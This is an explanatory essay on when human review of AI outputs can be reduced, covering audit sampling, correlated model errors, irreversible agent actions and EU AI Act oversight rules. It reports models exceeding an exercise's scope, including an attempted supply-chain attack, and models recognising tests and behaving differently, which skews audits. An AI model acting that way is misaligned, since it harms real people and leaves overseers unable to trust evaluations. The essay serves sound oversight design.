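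The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result can't rule out a recall only a little above 50%, because a search that detects half of all incidents would still find any given four of them about 6% of the time. The developers also knew about the four incidents before they ran the search, which may have made them easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

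Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of Claude models. Two copies of a model, or two models trained on similar text, may overlook the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match about 33% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, but neither study gives any reason to expect the overlap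 to shrink as models improve.

A second reviewer is much less useful when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would together miss 16% if their mistakes were independent. But if neither can detect 30% of all errors, and their other misses are independent, the pair misses about 31%, only 9 percentage points less than one reviewer alone. The same problem arises when a person reviews a model's output after learning the work by accepting its suggestions.

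An organisation also has to audit its automatic checks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Regularly sampling what the classifier had let through might have revealed the gap within weeks.

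### Open-ended outputs and irreversible actions

An indexer chooses from about 31,000 MeSH headings, and another indexer can identify which of the chosen headings are wrong. A model that writes a market analysis or plans an experiment doesn't choose from a fixed list, so two competent judges may disagree about whether its output contains an error. A judge with ten minutes will also find fewer errors than one with a day. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on how much time the organisation allows for checking, so a hurried audit makes human review look unnecessary.

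The harm from an agent's errors also varies more. Most wrong MeSH labels waste a little of a searcher's time. An agent that can send messages, publish software or move money may do no harm in a thousand tasks and then serious harm in the next.

In July 2026, AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a security exercise, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install.

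Later review cannot undo a sent message or a program that has already run, so actions like these have to be checked first. Checking first can be worthwhile under the break-even rule even when errors are rare. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and each error costs $50,000, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors saves an average of $30 per action. Wrongly blocking 1% of the good actions, at $100 each, costs about $1 per action, so a $10 check is well worth it. An audit sample of 1,050 actions would have about a one-in-three chance of containing no errors, and any it did contain would already have done their damage.

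An organisation should therefore sort an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them, as well as by error rate. Similarly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also distinguishes measures that can block harm, such as the review of proposed code changes, from monitoring after the fact. An agent can work on a draft in a closed test environment without review and still need someone's approval before the draft leaves that environment.

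### Audit samples that a model can recognise

MEDLINE's neural network labels an article the same way whether or not a curator will check the labels, so an audit sample of its records represents the rest. An advanced language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently, which could make an audit sample of its outputs misleading.

AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

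A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect more directly by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. It found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and that this had shaped a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of these changes. A model might have behaved better because it thought it was being tested, or it might have taken more risks because it thought nobody could be hurt.

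The effect on an audit is easy to work out. Let *r* be the share of audited cases that the model recognises, *T* its error rate in those and *U* its error rate in ordinary work. The audit measures:

*rT* + (1 − *r*)*U*

If the model recognises 80% of audited cases and errs in 1% of those, but errs in 10% of its ordinary work, the audited error rate will be about 2.8%. Auditing ten times as many cases will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. All the sampling arithmetic for indexing assumes that *T* and *U* are the same.

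This problem depends on how the organisation draws its sample. If it picks cases at random after the model has done its ordinary work, the model cannot tell while working which cases will be checked. Organisations that use AI for routine outputs should audit them this way, and should avoid giving the model any sign that some periods or users get more attention than others.

Drawing the sample afterwards doesn't work for rare and serious behaviour, which is what safety testers most want to know about. A random sample of ordinary work will hardly ever include an opportunity to steal data or disable a monitoring system. Testers have to construct these situations, and unrealistic details can reveal that they are tests. The specialists AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about how much testers can learn from them. According to the same report, existing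 oversight methods largely work for current systems. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties those methods rely on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the AISI exercise and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested.

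METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much this limits conclusions about safety. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were reliable. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

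If METR is right, the risk could stop being low with the next large gain in capability, and tests might not show the change if models recognise them as tests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a much stronger basis for ending human review, because its experts had independently coded 1,000 injury cases and its software could not distinguish a test case from a real one.

### When human review is the weaker check

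Some of the cases support removing people sooner. Injury coders were less accurate than the software, and Reuters' editors had little more than a minute each time they looked at a story. A person who approves an AI model's work that quickly may contribute nothing except taking the blame for errors, and colleagues may check the work less carefully because they believe someone already has.

Human review can raise the error rate when most outputs are already correct. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so to reduce errors a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. A reviewer who fixes 30% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs raises the error rate from 5% to 5.4%. As models improve, the required ratio rises, to 99 at an error rate of 1%.

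In research, people may already be worse than AI at judging some decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The share of cases in which Claude's choice held up against the researcher's rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Both figures probably overstate Claude's relative ability, because difficult points are where a researcher is most likely to have gone wrong.

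Review is also becoming the slow part of the work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. An organisation that counts only reviewers' pay in *k* will keep too much review, because *k* should also include the loss from each week that a sound result waits for a reviewer.

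These are good reasons to stop weak review of low-stakes, reversible outputs, and blind parallel review would usually show within weeks that a review is weak. They are much less persuasive for irreversible actions, because the evidence that the machine is the better judge of these comes mostly from tests it may have recognised as tests. A poor reviewer of irreversible actions is a reason to find a better reviewer or to stop letting the agent take those actions.

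### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In Europe, the law will partly determine whether human review can be phased out. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

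As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it is malfunctioning and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

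None of this requires anyone to check every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, selective review with audit samples could satisfy Article 14, as long as the overseers have real power to intervene and still know the work well enough to use it.

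The article would not cover most of the systems in the earlier cases. The Act's introductory text gives software that sorts incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, which the Act can exempt even in an otherwise high-risk area.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An employer that stops reviewing its software's rejections of job applicants in 2026 will therefore need, by the end of 2027, someone trained and authorised to overrule them.
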